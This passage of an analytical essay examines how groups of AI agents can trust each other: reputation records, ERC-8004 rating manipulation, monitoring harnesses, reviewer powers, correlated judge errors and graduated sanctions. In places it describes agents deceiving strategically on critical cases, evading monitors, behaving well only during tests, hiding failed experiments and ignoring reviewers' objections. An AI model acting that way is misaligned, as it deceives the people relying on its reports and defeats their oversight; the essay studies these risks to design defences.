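Hu and colleagues trace all eight preconditions to the fact that people have bodies that persist and suffer. Two of their replies to objections make this claim hard to defend. They say that corporations have reputations because shareholders and executives bear the losses, and that product reviews work because products are materially stable and manufacturers are liable for defects. Products can't remember or fear a penalty, so these replies imply that a record can be useful when the rated thing stays the same or someone is accountable for it. Agents often meet neither condition today, but rules could require both.

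The paper also does not measure experimentally how quickly agents' records lose their predictive value in practice. It discusses RepuNet, a reputation system that worked in simulated groups of language-model agents, but points out that the simulation kept identities and configurations fixed. The same objection applies to the MiniRep tests, which did not establish how often agents use names honestly on an open network.

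### Operators, configurations and deposits

The most direct remedy is to attach the record to whoever runs the agent. Törnberg proposes supporting such accountability with records of what agents did and which models they ran on. If an owner's agents have been right 40% of the time, a relaunched agent could start at 0.4 instead of a newcomer's 0.5, so a new name would bring no advantage. The owner also remembers penalties and can act on them.

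Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to weaken as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of a long chain may take the blame despite having little control. It would fail for agents that have no owner, such as programs that pay for their own computing. The patch group could refuse reports from agents without a responsible owner. It would lose some useful reports and would still have to watch for owners who hide behind a series of new companies.

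A record can also belong to a configuration, meaning a particular combination of model, prompt and tools. The operator publishes a digital fingerprint of these components, and a new record starts when the fingerprint changes. Hu and colleagues include this in their own alternative, where any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. Their argument is therefore much stronger against scores attached only to a name than against reputation in general.

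Deciding which changes should reset an agent's record is hard. If R writes a note after every patch and the fingerprint includes its notes, each patch resets R's record, so R never builds one. If the fingerprint excludes the notes, an attacker can poison them without changing the fingerprint. Owners may not know when the company hosting the model updates it. The group also needs evidence that R runs the published configuration, for example from special hardware that certifies which code it executed.

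If a reset follows any configuration change, an agent whose score has dropped to 0.36 could change one word in its prompt and return to the newcomer's score of 0.5. A reset should therefore remove the trust that the old configuration earned but keep its failures on record. One way is to start the new configuration at the operator's overall score whenever that is lower than a newcomer's.

Deposits make a name expensive without a waiting period. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, but say this replaces reputation with economic regulation. The deposit must also be much larger than the gain from lying if lies are rarely caught. The patch group's audit catches 8% of wrong verdicts, so a lie that gains R 1 unit requires a deposit of at least 1/0.08, or 12.5 units.

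A deposit of that size also penalizes honest agents. If the group takes the deposit for every wrong verdict it catches, an honest R that errs 30% of the time loses an average of 0.3 × 0.08 × 12.5 = 0.3 units per verdict. Being believed is worth only 0.2 to R, so it would do better to leave. Deposits therefore suit offences that the group can tell apart from mistakes, such as submitting a forged test log. Accusers may also lie, and another contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread proposes that anyone who reports an incident should post a bond.

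### What an identity check proves

"Know Your Agent" checks are named after the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Depending on the scheme, a check may establish who operates an agent, who authorised it to act, or whether it holds a safety certificate. A draft standard published by Ethereum would add five kinds of security check and combine them into a risk score from 0 to 100. Such checks can stop an impostor from using R's name, and the patch group can use them to find out whom to hold responsible, but they leave R's accuracy unchanged at 70%.

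The most widely deployed scheme is ERC-8004 (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), proposed in August 2025. It keeps its records on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly so that no single company controls them. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, the standard was still a draft in September 2026, though two of its three registries had been running since January and were available on more than twenty networks.

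The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The number is a token that its owner can sell, and as Singh warns, the agent's reputation transfers to the buyer. The owner can also change the file or the agent's software and keep the same number. According to an early version of the specification published by Ethereum, the protocol "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

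The reputation registry stores feedback from clients for others to interpret. In the early version, an agent had to authorise each client before the client could give it a score from 0 to 100. This limited spam but let a dishonest agent choose its own reviewers. In the deployed version, any account except those of the agent's owner and operators can rate the agent, using almost any number.

The validation registry would come closest to showing that an agent's work is right. An agent's owner asks a named validator to score a piece of work from 0 to 100. Some validators might repeat the task and lose a deposit if they report falsely. Others might only confirm which code ran, and that code can still produce a wrong verdict. Because the owner picks the validator, readers also need to know whether the validator is reliable. Singh reports that the official deployment doesn't include this registry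 while its designers rework it, so the question is mostly theoretical for now.

### Measured use and abuse

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback record on the three busiest blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
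| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and almost no feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use.

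The flags are less certain than the other figures. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source, but a company that sets up accounts for its customers could produce the same pattern. They found that the largest of these groups worked through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels, which suggests automation. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged feedback raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

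The registry offers little protection against manipulated ratings. R's owner needed 20 perfect ratings to raise its average from 70 to 90, which would cost about five cents at the median price on Base. The deployed contract doesn't limit ratings to 100, so a single rating of 290 would also work, since (700 + 290)/11 = 90. A competitor could reduce R's average to zero with one rating of −700.

Little money was at stake in most cases. The median agent on Base for which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments had received $0.70, which is still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. The study shows that the record is easy to falsify, but not how many buyers were deceived, because it didn't examine whether the manipulation caused anyone a loss.

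Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, evidence of a real transaction, and medians instead of averages. One absurd rating has little effect on a median, but an attacker can move it by adding about as many fake ratings as there are genuine ones. For an agent with ten genuine ratings, that takes about ten accounts. Proof of payment also offers limited protection, because an owner can buy from its own agent and keep the money. Xiong and colleagues therefore also propose limiting each funder's influence, however many accounts it uses. Some services already apply their own filters. For example, Quicknode, which runs a website for browsing the registries, gives less weight to feedback from accounts with little history.

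*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the number of registered identities had passed 550,000 by October 2026. Its payment system gets around Cheng and Friedman's theorem by treating agents asymmetrically, starting from a few trusted ones. Each link between two agents has a limit on how much one will risk on the other, and a payment goes through only if a chain of links with enough unused capacity connects buyer and seller. If honest agents have two links to an attacker's accounts, each with a limit of 10, they can have at most 20 at risk, whether the attacker runs four accounts or 10,000. The capacity a payment uses is restored if the buyer is satisfied and permanently lost if the buyer complains.

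This limits the damage that false identities can do, but it doesn't make any seller's reports more accurate. The limit also applies only to the payment. If the patch group pays R one dollar for a verdict and the patch then disables the group's program, the limit doesn't cover most of the loss.

### Constraints in advance

Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with what they call behavioural harnesses. A harness ties an agent's identity to its configuration, monitors its actions as they happen, and automatically restricts or stops the agent when it departs from its declared behaviour. They present this as a change of approach, leave the design unfinished, and acknowledge that agents may learn to evade the monitoring.

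For the patch group, a harness might run R in a closed environment, take test logs directly from the test software, and block any "works" verdict without a passing log. This would work even before R has a record, and whether or not penalties affect R's behavior. It would also stop R from claiming a test it never ran. But confirming that R followed the procedure doesn't confirm that its verdict is right. If the tests never run the changed code, the harness will let a bad patch through, and the group will learn of the error only when the program breaks. With a reputation record, the group can use that late evidence to change how it treats R's next verdict.

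The two approaches also compete for the same testing time. Suppose R and another agent, T, each deliver 100 verdicts, and R makes 30 errors while T makes 5. Rerunning the full test suite on a wrong verdict exposes the error 80% of the time, so rerunning it on all 200 verdicts would leave 7 errors. If the group has time for only 100 reruns and picks verdicts at random, 21 errors remain. If it uses the agents' records and checks only R's verdicts, 11 remain.

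If only R were checked, T's owner could install a worse model unnoticed. Moving ten of the reruns to T leaves about 13 errors instead of 11. But if T's accuracy then fell to 50%, those ten reruns would expose about four errors on average, compared with fewer than one before the drop.

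## When does review by other agents help?

Rerunning a patch's tests shows whether the patch passes them, but not whether they were the right tests. Many reports also contain nothing to rerun. In either case, a group can have a second agent read the first one's work. Whether this helps depends on how good the reviewer is and on what the rules let it do.

### Three powers of a reviewer

Suppose S reviews R's verdicts. The rules could let S advise by attaching a comment, leaving R or the group to decide what to do about it. They could let S block a verdict on stated grounds, such as a log showing that the patch fails a test. Or they could let S replace R's verdict with its own whenever the two disagree.

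The power to replace is risky because S can spoil correct verdicts as well as repair wrong ones. If R is right with probability a, and S repairs a share r of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share s of the right ones, accuracy after review is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r.

A reviewer that helps a weak agent can easily harm a strong one. Suppose agent R is right 70% of the time, and reviewer S corrects half of R's errors but spoils a quarter of its correct verdicts. Accuracy then falls to 67.5%, although S is twice as likely to fix a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one. Review would improve accuracy only if S spoiled less than about 21% of R's correct verdicts. If S reviewed agent T, which is right 95% of the time, and still corrected half the errors, the limit would be about 2.6%.

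If S must show a failing test log before it can overturn anything, it will correct fewer errors, say 30% of them. But if good patches rarely fail the tests, S will almost never change a right answer to a wrong one, and R's accuracy will rise to 79%.

### One review under two rules

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured how often reviewers fix bad decisions and spoil good ones. In each task, the reviewer sees seven options and a proposal to choose one of them. The choice must satisfy a fixed constraint and should be the best overall of the options that satisfy it.

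In the spatial-policy tasks, seven imaginary people each have an ideal policy, represented as a point in space. One of them is protected, so the chosen policy must be close enough to that person's ideal. The best permitted policy has the smallest total distance to all seven ideals, with some people counting for more than others. In the portfolio tasks, the options are sets of public projects. A permitted set stays within a budget and covers enough of a protected group, and the best one brings the most public benefit.

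Ali created 96 tasks of each type and tested each with three proposals: the best option, one that broke the constraint, and one that was permitted but not the best. The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, open-weight models far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

The reviewer filled in a form stating whether the proposal broke the constraint, which option it recommended, and the figures for both. Ali then applied two rules to the same form. Under broad authority, the recommendation became the decision. Under the "evidence gate", the recommendation became the decision only if software confirmed from the task data that the proposal broke the constraint and the recommended option did not. Because both rules used the same review, any difference in the outcome came from the rule.

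The table shows how the gate changed the share of tasks that ended with the best option, in percentage points compared with broad authority.

| Tasks and reviewer | Proposal already best | Proposal broke the constraint | Permitted but not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen 8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial, Mistral 24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen 8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral 24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

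With broad authority, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct spatial proposals with worse ones. Under the gate, no correct proposal was made worse, as its design guarantees. The gate also prevented every improvement to a permitted proposal. This made little difference on the spatial tasks, where Qwen had found the best policy in only 2 of 96 such cases and Mistral in 6. The loss was much larger on the portfolio tasks, where Mistral had found the best set in 84 of 96 cases.

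The figure of 85 in 96 reflects these particular reviewers more than review in general. Across all 288 spatial reviews, broad authority ended with the best policy 23 times for Qwen and 24 times for Mistral, about 8%. Picking one of the seven options at random would have succeeded 14% of the time. In an easier version, where only one policy satisfied the constraint, the gate saved just 8 of 96 correct proposals from Qwen and 5 from Mistral.

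Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the results, though. On the portfolio tasks, Mistral ended with the best set in 87.5% of cases when the proposal was permitted but not the best, and in only 59.4% when the proposal was already the best. A reviewer that ignored the proposal and solved the task from scratch would do equally well in both situations. Mistral seems to have responded to a request for review as if it were a request for changes.

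### How common each kind of proposal is

Neither rule wins everywhere, so the choice depends on what the reviewer usually receives. Let π_C, π_V and π_U be the shares of proposals that are correct, that violate the constraint, and that are permitted but suboptimal. Let each δ be the gate's effect on that kind of proposal, as in the table. The gate's overall effect is

Δ = π_C·δ_C + π_V·δ_V + π_U·δ_U.

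For Mistral on the portfolio tasks this is 40.6π_C − 87.5π_U, since the gate made no difference to proposals that broke the constraint. If 60% of proposals are correct, 10% break the constraint and 30% are suboptimal, Δ is 24.4 − 26.3, or about −2 points, so broad authority does slightly better. If the author improves and the shares become 75%, 10% and 15%, the gate wins by about 17 points. The two rules break even when correct proposals make up

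87.5 / (40.6 + 87.5) = 68.3%

of those that satisfy the constraint. The corresponding threshold is 46.2% for Qwen on the portfolio tasks, and only 2.3% and 6.6% for the two models on the spatial tasks.

This calculation counts only whether the final choice is the best one, so it treats breaking the budget and missing a slightly better project as equally bad. In every test with equal numbers of each kind of proposal, the gate raised the share of choices that satisfied the constraint, by between 1.0 and 28.5 percentage points. A group that cares mainly about the constraint may therefore prefer the gate even where Δ is negative.

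Ali also had the models write their own proposals for the spatial tasks and then review them in a separate call. Qwen wrote 8 correct proposals, 14 that broke the constraint and 74 that were suboptimal, mostly because it chose whatever suited the protected person best. With broad authority, its reviews corrected 2 wrong proposals and made 7 of the 8 correct ones wrong. With the gate, they corrected 1 and made none wrong. Mistral's reviews corrected 6 proposals and made 4 wrong under broad authority, and changed nothing under the gate. These proportions come from one prompt on artificial tasks, so a group that wants to use the formula has to measure its own.

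The evidence in the experiment is also unusually easy to check. Software that can confirm a broken constraint from the task data could also have found it, so the reviewer is needed only to suggest a replacement. The gate should be more valuable where a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, S might spend hours searching for an input that crashes the patched program, but anyone can then run that input in seconds. As Ali points out, the gate would protect bad decisions if a constraint left out something important.

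### The option to leave a proposal alone

The original form always called for a recommendation, which may have encouraged reviewers to change the proposal even though they could recommend keeping it. Ali therefore added a field with three choices: retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate because the reviewer can't verify the comparison. Ali tested the new form on 48 of the spatial tasks, again with all three kinds of proposal.

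Qwen then retained all 48 correct proposals, most of which it had spoiled under the old form. It also retained all 48 suboptimal proposals and 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced every correct proposal, including the 5 it had left alone under the old form, and 3 of the replacements broke the constraint. But it repaired 47 of the 48 proposals that broke the constraint and changed 30 of the 48 suboptimal proposals to the best choice. Neither model ever escalated.

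The same three words made one reviewer passive but didn't make the other interfere less, so a designer can't assume that a reviewer will use an option just because the form offers it. A gate behind the form would have blocked Mistral's wrong replacements, but also its 30 improvements. Ali suggests, but didn't test, that a reviewer could act alone on violations it can prove and send other improvements to a vote, a person or a check that uses more resources.

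Asking the reviewer for more evidence on the form didn't reliably help. When Ali required the reviewer to copy out the recommended policy's total distance, Qwen's correct decisions fell from 23 to 17 of 288, while Mistral's rose from 24 to 34. Mistral also made more choices that broke the constraint, and the software could no longer read 38 of its 288 forms.

### Advice that the author can ignore

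A reviewer that can only advise can't spoil the work by itself, but its good objections may also have no effect. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished research papers, then asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days and $3,000 for model use. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts as they worked.

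The human authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI reviews had already raised many of the same objections, but the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on in the same direction, according to the team's summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that ten rounds of self-review on one paper never produced a recommendation to accept. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several reviewing tools and cited it in their final reports.

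Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that agents had written them. Still, the agents had useful criticism and didn't act on it, so a better reviewer might not have helped much. *aiXiv* (2025), which describes a platform for papers by AI systems, reports, however, that proposals and papers improved over rounds of AI review and revision. Advice may work better for faults that an author can fix by rewriting than for those that require abandoning an idea. To strengthen advice without letting S overrule R, the patch group could require R to answer each objection with a new test, not just a caveat, or withdraw its verdict.

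### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Groups often add reviewers hoping that one will notice what another misses. This works only to the extent that the reviewers miss different things.

Let c be the correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 30% of the time. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 30% of the time if c = 0, but 72% of the time if c = 0.6.

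To see what this does to a panel, record each reviewer's result as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let σ² be the variance of that number. The average over n independent reviewers has a variance of σ²/n. If every pair has correlation c, the variance is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n.

The panel's average therefore varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent reviewers. Five reviewers with c = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/c, here about 1.7.

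Unanimous verdicts are much less reliable when reviewers' errors are correlated. In a simple model, five reviewers are each right 70% of the time. They share a single judgement on 60% of patches and judge independently on the rest. Their unanimous verdicts are wrong 27% of the time, compared with 1.4% if they always judged independently.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, effective votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0%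 of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

The models were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent. Giving the more accurate models greater weight raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so tracking each reviewer's accuracy helps little when the reviewers tend to make the same errors.

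Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still counted as only 2.7 independent reviewers. When the models had to pick the better of two answers in a test with a definite answer key, the panel counted as 2.0. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for open-ended work such as reviewing code, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

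*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. It also shows how treating such judges' votes as independent can distort research that uses them. In simulated samples of 100 pairs of answers, the analysis found a statistically significant preference in 79% of samples when it counted all ten votes on each pair as independent, but in only 52% when it counted each pair as a single observation.

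### Choosing reviewers that fail differently

Törnberg proposes drawing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. On Kohli's evidence, mixing families helps only a little. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies, had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.9 independent reviewers, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

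It therefore makes sense to choose reviewers by how much their measured errors overlap rather than by brand. The patch group can test candidates on patches with known faults and compare which faults each one misses. Two reviewers with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 1.25 independent reviewers, and two with a correlation of 0.2 count as 1.67. A slightly weaker reviewer may be the better addition if it misses different faults from the others.

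Törnberg also proposes that reviewers record their first judgements before they see anyone else's. This prevents agents from conforming to each other's answers, but it can't remove errors that come from the models' training. Kohli's models never saw one another's answers, and their nine votes were still equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Asking the reviewers to think step by step didn't make the panel more independent either. In Kohli's test, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

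Authors and reviewers also need to be separated. A reviewer that is a copy of the author is likely to accept the reasoning that misled the author. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026), a design for large groups of research agents, goes further. Its "skeptics" try to replicate or refute other agents' results, and they never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Three judges also score each research proposal without seeing each other's scores. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bet worth taking.

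Asking judges separate questions can make them more useful, even if they run on the same model, because each has to assess something different. In a first deployment, the method and value judges' average scores were within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, while the boldness judge's average was about twelve points lower. The similar averages don't show whether the method and value judges were redundant, because the two could still have disagreed about individual proposals.

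Separation can also fail outside the official channels, so two laboratories that never exchange messages can still end up relying on the same source. In one funded project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results.

### Reviewers that run the code

Giving a reviewer new evidence may make its review more independent than giving it a different model would. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of statistical analyses of data collected over time. The AI reviewers raised few of the points that people raised, but by reading and running the code they found faults that people had missed. Some programs ran without error messages but computed the wrong quantity. For example, some analysed simulated data instead of the real data, which made the reported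 results meaningless, and others read the data in reverse chronological order.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that papers by three coding agents scored lower when review covered code and logs as well as text. The drop was 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Some papers described components missing from the code, and others gave settings that differed from the code's. A reviewer that reads only the paper can't detect these mismatches, however capable it is.

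Running the code also has limits. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a system that checks whether a paper's claims match its code, and cautions that the two can match perfectly even when the experiment is badly designed or rests on a false assumption. Missing data or a lack of computing power can also make a correct result impossible to reproduce.

### Conferences and journals run by agents

Scientific publishing by agents offers some evidence about review on a larger scale. Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its lead author. The conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). Three AI reviewers assessed each complete paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that these reviewers ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and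 Claude Sonnet 4, and that the organisers had shown them example reviews from a leading human conference.

Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I* reports that a human expert then assessed each of the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organisers chose 48 for the conference. The experts could find bad papers that the AI panel had let through, but not good papers that it had rejected, because they never assessed those. To measure both kinds of error, people would also have to read a random sample of the rejected papers.

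A larger experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. In it, 936 agents from 35 laboratories chose their own hypotheses within broad themes set by people, published 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* quotes the study's conclusion that interaction among agents "was not sufficient by itself to ensure scientific rigour". When reviewers judged only the text, agents often overstated findings of no effect and overlooked errors in the code.

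In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers also ran the code and repeated experiments on the original data, and they caught flaws that text-only reviews had missed. *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, reports that across the whole experiment, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of the 156 cases where somebody tested important criticisms by rerunning code and checking data. Those 156 cases had already drawn serious criticism, so the reversal rate can't be applied to all 936 studies. The reversals show that exchanging arguments had often failed to correct a wrong conclusion.

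The experiment's favourable ratings deserve more caution. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human papers without knowing who wrote them. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that the agents' papers averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the human papers 7.00. The human papers scored slightly higher for novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance. AI judges may share the agents' idea of what a rigorous paper looks like, so the gap in rigour could partly reflect taste. The study has not yet passed peer review, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened.

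### Why should an agent review carefully?

Reviewing takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to others. Human scientists review papers partly out of professional duty, which agents don't have, and agents can produce papers much faster than people can. Törnberg proposes an "evaluate-to-publish" system, in which operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. A submission that needs more reviewing uses more credits.

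If each submission needs three reviews and each adequate review earns one credit, an operator has to review three papers for every one it submits. The number of reviews then grows with the number of papers. But an operator can earn the credits with three superficial reviews, so Törnberg suggests that reviews be reviewed too.

How much checking this requires depends on the penalty. Suppose a careful review takes 1 unit more effort than a superficial one, a credit is worth 3 units, and a check detects a superficial review 80% of the time. If a reviewer that fails a check loses only the credit for that review, the journal must check at least 1/(0.8 × 3), or about 42%, of reviews to make care worthwhile. If the reviewer loses five credits, checking about 8% is enough. But careful reviewers also lose five credits when a checker misjudges them, and a new operator that can't absorb that loss may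 stay away.

Checks work best where the answer is known. A journal could mix papers containing planted errors with real submissions and see which reviewers find the errors. The patch group could do the same with patches it knows are faulty. Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other would be simpler, but, like peer prediction, it can reward a shared mistake. Rewarding them only for finding faults would be no better, because they would gain by inventing faults. S should therefore get the same reward for a careful rerun whether it confirms or overturns R's verdict.

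Törnberg would also let authors appeal to an independent reviewer and would make editors' powers depend on how well their past decisions held up. An appeal helps little if the second reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If each reviewer is wrong 30% of the time, an independent second reviewer would correct 70% of the first's wrong decisions, while one whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's would correct only 28%.

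Appeals can also make collusion easier by putting authors in contact with reviewers. Asaria and colleagues keep the two apart for this reason, and warn that any right to rebut a review would reopen direct contact. A journal could allow appeals and still guard against collusion if the author sends its evidence to a new reviewer from another operator and never learns who wrote the first review.

Agents also need a reward for reporting failed experiments, because otherwise they have a reason to hide them or present them as successes. Törnberg proposes judging whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important. A sound negative result could then enter the record, and its importance would affect only how prominently the journal shows it. He also wants rewards for replications and for criticism after publication, and links from each correction to the later work that relied on the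 faulty claim.

Asaria and colleagues tackle the same problem through funding. Their agents compete for computing time with research proposals, so a laboratory receives its reward before anyone knows the result, and a negative finding does not reduce that reward. Skeptics compete for the same computing time with proposals to test other agents' claims. In a run with about ten thousand agents, they submitted around 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants. One laboratory found that building a language model out of a smaller trained one saved some computing. Another, with no stake in that result, rebuilt the whole experiment under stricter accounting and found an advantage more than twice as large, equivalent to about 30% less computing. Several others tested the claim and did not all agree.

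That disagreement is useful because a panel that only read the first paper could not have produced it. But no outside reviewer has assessed the papers, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their design with other ways of organising the same agents. Törnberg's proposals are at an earlier stage. He has built them into MoltJournal, a journal he runs for research agents. It publishes its rules in machine-readable form and logs every decision publicly, but he reports no results from it.

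Early signs suggest agents may need less encouragement than people to admit failure. In the alphaXiv experiment, some groups of agents reported negative findings as often as positive ones and publicly withdrew mistaken claims before publication. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that AI reviewers gave credit for honesty about negative results, which it says human reviewers would not count as a strength. But if reviewers reward honesty about failure by itself, an agent can earn credit by running experiments that were never likely to succeed. Asaria and colleagues' value judge, which assesses whether work is worth its cost before it starts, offers some protection against this.

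## When should an agent be muted or excluded?

When audits show that an agent is often wrong, the obvious response is to stop listening to it. It is usually better to keep listening and give its reports less weight. If an agent is right with probability p and errs independently of the others, the best weight for its vote is

ln(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of its odds of being right. R, which is right 70% of the time, gets a weight of 0.85, and an agent that is right 95% of the time gets 2.94. An agent that guesses gets zero, which has the same effect on the decision as excluding it. Below 50% the weight turns negative. An agent that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its "works" counts as evidence that the patch fails, and the group learns as much from it as from R.

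Excluding an agent with a known accuracy throws information away, unless the agent is guessing. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. Excluding two of them lowers that to 78%.

### When a low weight is not enough

The formula needs a value for p, and sometimes no past record provides one. If R's owner replaces the model every week, last week's accuracy is weak evidence of this week's. The formula also assumes that agents' errors are independent, so it gives full weight to a copy that only repeats another agent's mistakes.

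Strategic agents cause more trouble. A deceiver that lies about only one patch in ten, the critical one, is still right 90% of the time. That gives it a weight of 2.2, enough to outvote two honest agents that are each right 70% of the time. Negative weights don't help against such an agent, because once it learns that the group reverses its verdicts, it can mislead the group by telling the truth.

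Finally, reading reports takes time and computing power. If the group has one agent that is right 90% of the time, adding three independent reports that are each right 70% of the time raises its accuracy only to 91%. If each wrong verdict loses 5 units, the three reports together save 0.05 units per patch on average. If reading them uses more than that, the group should ignore them, even if their senders are honest.

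### Most exclusions can be wrong

Suppose 5 of a network's 100 agents deliberately send false reports. A test flags 90% of these bad agents but also 10% of the 95 good ones. Excluding every flagged agent would remove an average of 4.5 bad agents and 9.5 good ones, so about two thirds of the exclusions would be wrong. That share is so high because bad agents are rare. If half of the agents were bad, only 10% of the exclusions would be wrong.

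Excluding all 14 may still be sensible. If each bad agent does harm H and each good one contributes G, exclusion benefits the network when 4.5H is more than 9.5G, or when H is more than about 2.1 times G. H is probably far larger than that for agents that can change a payment system, but it may well be smaller for agents that only comment on patches.

A second test makes an exclusion much more likely to be correct. Suppose the first flag brings only a warning, and the network excludes an agent only if the next test flags it too. The network then removes 4.05 bad agents and 0.95 good ones, so 19% of the exclusions are wrong. This assumes that the two tests err independently. If both flag an honest agent because of its unusual log format, the second test gives that agent no extra protection.

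Excluding an agent and then allowing an appeal to an equally accurate and independent second test would produce the same final numbers as giving a warning before that test. But a bad agent that is warned keeps its rights until the second test, while a good agent that is wrongly excluded loses its rights until it wins its appeal. Warnings are therefore better suited to minor rights, and immediate suspension with a quick appeal is better suited to dangerous ones.

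Warnings also have to expire. Over 20 tests, a good agent has a 61% chance of collecting at least two flags, so a rule that excludes agents after any two flags would eventually remove most good agents. If the two flags must come in a row, the chance falls to 16%, and the rule still removes 97% of bad agents within four tests. Even then, permanent exclusion would shut out about one good agent in six over 20 tests.

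The patch group could readmit an excluded agent if it correctly judges at least eight of ten patches whose faults the group already knows. An agent that is right 90% of the time would pass this test in 93% of attempts, and one that guesses would pass in 5%. R would pass in only 38%, so the group has to decide whether it wants agents of that quality back. A deceiver can pass by behaving well during the test, so the test patches should look like ordinary work.

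### Graduated sanctions for agents that forget

Ostrom argued in 1990 that human communities which had managed shared resources for a long time tended to punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts this idea to AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Its sanctions escalate from a warning to a limit on how often the agent may contribute, then to suspension of some privileges, and finally to a ban.

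Many agents don't remember earlier sessions, so a warning alone may have no effect on them. Johnson therefore wants the system to enforce each restriction itself and to publish every agent's status where the agent and its operator can look it up. At the higher levels, the system also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and repair it. (An operator can still bring an excluded agent back under a new name unless the record follows the operator.)

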